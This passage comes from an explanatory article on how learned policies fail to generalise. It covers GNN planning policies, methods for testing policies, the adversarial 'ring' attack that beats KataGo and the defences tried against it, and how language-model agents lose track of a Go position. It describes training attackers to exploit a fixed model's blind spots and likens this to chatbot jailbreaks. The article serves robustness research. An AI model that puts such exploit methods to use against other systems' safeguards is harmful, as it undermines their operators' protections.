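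The simplest way of training on these data worked badly. In the tower example, lifting c leads to a plan of five actions, while picking up d first leads to one of seven. A network that predicts 5 for both has no error on the data, because the data contain only the first action. Müller and colleagues found that their networks did something close to this and so chose almost at random. They added a penalty whenever the prediction for another action was less than one step above the length of the planner's plan. In the example, any prediction below 6 for picking up d counts as an error.

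The next table shows how far the policies scaled, with the same relational GNN in every column. The tests stopped at 100 objects, or 1,000 in VisitAll.

| Domain | Value of each state | Cost of each action | Cost of each action, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 52 | 5 | 54 |
| Floortile | none solved | none solved | 60 |
| Gripper | 100 | 36 | 100 |
| Logistics | 47 | 50 | 100 |
| Rovers | 53 | 36 | 100 |
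| VisitAll | 256 | 256 | 961 |

The last two columns use the same input and the same plans. The penalized version also had a higher learning rate, according to the paper, although the paper lists the same value for both. Even so, the Floortile result is strong evidence that the earlier zeros came from training. This policy solved 36.7 percent of the competition's Floortile instances, more than twice as many as LAMA's first search solved within the same one-minute limit.

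The results on Logistics and Rovers are more surprising because both domains need a third variable. The input for action costs includes an extra object for each legal action, but in the two delivery states these objects are as symmetric as the trucks and packages, so the network still cannot distinguish the states. Preventing the policies from revisiting states helps, but they had at most 200 steps on the largest instances, so they can't have succeeded by wandering for very long. States where the expressive limit forces a mistake may be fairly rare in random Logistics instances.

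### Looking for failures on purpose

Estimates of coverage from random instances can miss rare failures. Müller and colleagues, for example, measured coverage at each size to within about ten percentage points, so their evaluation would not reveal a state that causes failure once in a thousand instances. Policy testing searches for such states deliberately.

One way to find a policy's failures is to start from recorded episodes and repeatedly modify the ones closest to failure. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method that does this without running the policy during the search. The tester then has to check that the policy would behave as it does in the modified episodes.

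A failure also has to be avoidable to count against the policy, since some states have no solution. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes two approaches from 2022 to identifying avoidable failures. Steinmetz and colleagues count a policy as having a bug if another policy does better, and use planning heuristics to detect this without computing the better policy. They assume that the action rules are known and deterministic. Eniser and colleagues count a policy as having a bug if it solves a problem but fails on an easier version of it.

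For the task of clearing x, a tester could make the task easier by removing the top block of the tower. A policy that succeeds with three blocks above x but fails with two has a bug, and confirming it doesn't require a planner. *Gimitest* (2026) applied this idea to Cart Pole, where a policy moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. The easier version starts with the pole closer to vertical. The test found over 100 cases where the policy balanced the pole from the harder start but dropped it from the easier one.

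Tests like these can reveal failures but can't prove that none are left. The two-rule policy for clear(x) has been proved correct for every tower, because its rules are short enough to reason about. A network with millions of weights has no such short set of rules, and experts may use it for years without finding its mistakes.

### How a weak player beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to it are its *liberties*. When the opponent fills the last one, the group comes off the board.

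KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a network with tree search, as AlphaZero does. The number of *visits* measures how much KataGo searches before each move. At 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best human players.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It first won by getting KataGo to pass too early, but a hard-coded rule about passing stopped this completely. They then trained a new attacker against KataGo with this rule. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds and captures the ring. The table shows how often it beat the strongest KataGo network of the time, without the passing rule.

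| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The attacker loses to amateurs but beats KataGo because KataGo misevaluates the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The strategy is simple enough that one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

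### Counting liberties around a ring

David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed an explanation in the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network at the time was convolutional, so most information travelled from each point to its neighbours, one step at a time. This suits a simple method of counting liberties, in which a running total moves along the group and grows at each stone. In a row of five stones with two liberties beside each, the total at the end is ten.

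A ring of stones has no end, so the network can keep counting around it and include the same liberties two or three times. It then judges a group safe when the group has few liberties left. To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of which points it had already included, which is harder to learn. Wu estimated that large rings that are not already safe for other reasons occur naturally in fewer than 0.1 percent of games, so the network had few chances to learn the better method.

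When Wu edited a position to break the ring but left the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement consistently disappeared. This supported the general explanation, and he was more than 70 percent confident that it was right. Wang and colleagues compared positions with and without a complete ring and found that a few of the network's internal channels differed strongly. Later training on ring positions changed the same channels.

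The problem resembles the GNNs' inability to distinguish a ring of six objects from two triangles, but the limit is different. A network can tell points on a Go board apart by their fixed positions relative to the edges. Wu's explanation is about which method is easiest to learn.

### Three attempts at a defence

If rings were missing from the training data, adding them should help. KataGo's network could clearly learn to handle ring positions once its training included them. From December 2022, the training run started 0.08 percent of its games from such positions, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker then won none of its 50 games against a network from May 2023, even when KataGo used only 32 visits.

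But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new networks, it won again with slightly different rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, they alternated nine times between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training a new attacker. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which distant points can exchange information directly.

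| Defence | KataGo's visits | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, May 2023 network | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attacks in the table use rings. To a human player, the new rings differ only slightly from the old ones and are no harder to defend against. The networks learned to handle the kinds of ring they had trained on, but not rings in general. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the networks lack a representation of ring-shaped groups that amateurs acquire easily.

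The defences did make attacks harder. Another attacker won 81 percent of its games against the nine-round defence at 512 visits, but only 4 percent at 4,096. Many more rounds with more varied attackers might produce a general solution.

The transformer's losses show that the weakness doesn't require a convolutional network. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training causes it, since a program that plays only copies of itself never plays an opponent that exploits its blind spots. The result is also consistent with Wu's point about rare data, although his account of how the network counts may not apply to transformers.

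Architecture may still matter to some extent. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Lin and colleagues alternated convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 of the original attacker's games, this lowered their measure of the attack's chance of success from 70 to 24 percent. However, they didn't train a new attacker against their network, and new attackers defeated the earlier defences. KataGo switched to transformers for self-play in August 2026. The project's announcements report stronger and more efficient networks but no results against ring attacks.

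The evidence suggests that the networks misjudge rings because rings are rare in the training data and training settles on a partial solution. None of these experiments shows that the networks cannot represent a correct judgement of rings.

### Why search did not fix the mistake

Tree search does not reliably correct this error, because KataGo evaluates the positions in its tree with the same network. In thousands of continuations, the ring is still on the board and the network still judges it safe. Because the error is the same every time, it does not cancel out across these estimates as random errors largely would. The search detects the problem only when it follows a line nearly to the capture, and the network's move probabilities may direct it elsewhere.

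More search helps because a larger tree reaches more of these lines, which explains why the attacker's success rate fell from 97 to 72 percent. With unlimited search, KataGo should find the right moves, but each further improvement takes a great deal of computation.

A program can also search for a proof. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyses 83 problems that such programs have solved. To prove that a group survives, a solver must find an answer to every move the opponent could make in the parts of the board that can affect the result. Networks help choose which moves to examine, but a bad suggestion only wastes time, because the proof doesn't depend on an estimated chance of winning. These solvers handle local problems, not whole games.

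In Scientific American, Wu describes strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

### How planners fail

LAMA's heuristics also make systematic errors, such as treating a walk past the spanners as progress. As in the Go solvers, a bad estimate slows the search but doesn't make an invalid plan look valid. With limits of one minute and 8 GB of memory, LAMA's first search solved an average of 54.9 percent of the instances in the seven competition domains that Müller and colleagues tested. With an hour and 90 GB, LAMA solved about 67 percent in the same domains. In the remaining cases it stops without a plan, and the user knows this before any action is carried out.

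A reactive policy acts immediately, so its failure may become visible only after it has done something irreversible, such as using up the last gluten-free ingredients. A user with a correct model can avoid this by simulating the policy first. The simulation shows whether the policy reaches the goal, but it doesn't provide another plan if the policy fails.

Both approaches have the same difficulty when the model is wrong. If the action pickup lacks the precondition handempty, LAMA's plan may be valid in the model but fail when executed. Replanning with the same model can repeat the mistake, so this error is systematic too. An incorrectly added precondition may instead lead LAMA to report that no plan exists when one does. A policy trained in a faulty simulator can learn the same false assumptions.

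An agent can notice such errors only by comparing the state its model predicted with the state it observes. Correcting a single precondition may be enough to repair a STRIPS model, and the repair then applies to every instance of the domain. KataGo's developers had no single rule to correct, and each round of training fixed the errors for only some kinds of ring.

### Language models that reason and use tools

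A language-model agent usually writes out its reasoning before it acts, and it may run programs, so the limits on a single pass through a network don't apply to the agent as a whole. The limits on polynomial computation still apply, but they seldom matter for small problems.

An agent that reasons in writing can still lose track of the state. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) reports that language models have more trouble understanding a Go position as the list of moves gets longer, whereas KataGo, which receives the current board, doesn't have this problem. *TsuGO* (2026) examined language models' wrong answers to Go life-and-death problems. In many, the model never considered the right line of play or accepted a weak line as decisive. In others, the board it was reasoning about no longer matched the moves it had written down.

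A program that maintains the board would prevent mistakes in tracking the position but not mistakes in judging it. If the model misjudges a position, longer reasoning can repeat the misjudgement in every line it considers, much as KataGo's search did. An independent check, such as a plan validator, does not rely on the model's judgement. Calling a planner also helps, but the model must then describe the domain correctly, and a missing precondition can again lead to an invalid plan.

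Adam Gleave, who worked on the Go attacks, argues in the same Scientific American article that these attacks make it unlikely that developers will soon eliminate jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its restrictions. The analogy is reasonable as a warning about defences against known attacks, but it's less useful for explaining jailbreaks, because language models don't learn mainly by playing against themselves.

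It is even harder to attribute a language model's failure to limited expressiveness. Outside researchers usually cannot inspect the training data, compare saved versions or retrain the largest models with another objective. They can repeat a task, vary its details and supply missing information, but they cannot use these tests to distinguish a limit of the architecture from a gap in the training data.

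*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tested a language model on pairs of Go positions in which the same move puts a group in *atari*, leaving it with exactly one liberty, in one position but not in the other. The model judged both positions correctly in only 14.6 percent of pairs and answered "atari" for both in 58.1 percent. It was also less accurate for larger groups. This pattern suggests that the model reacts to signs that a group has few liberties without counting them reliably, which is the kind of shortcut that the argument about expressive limits predicts. But a model that writes out its steps could count the liberties one at a time, so the result is at least as likely to reflect what the model learned as what it can represent.
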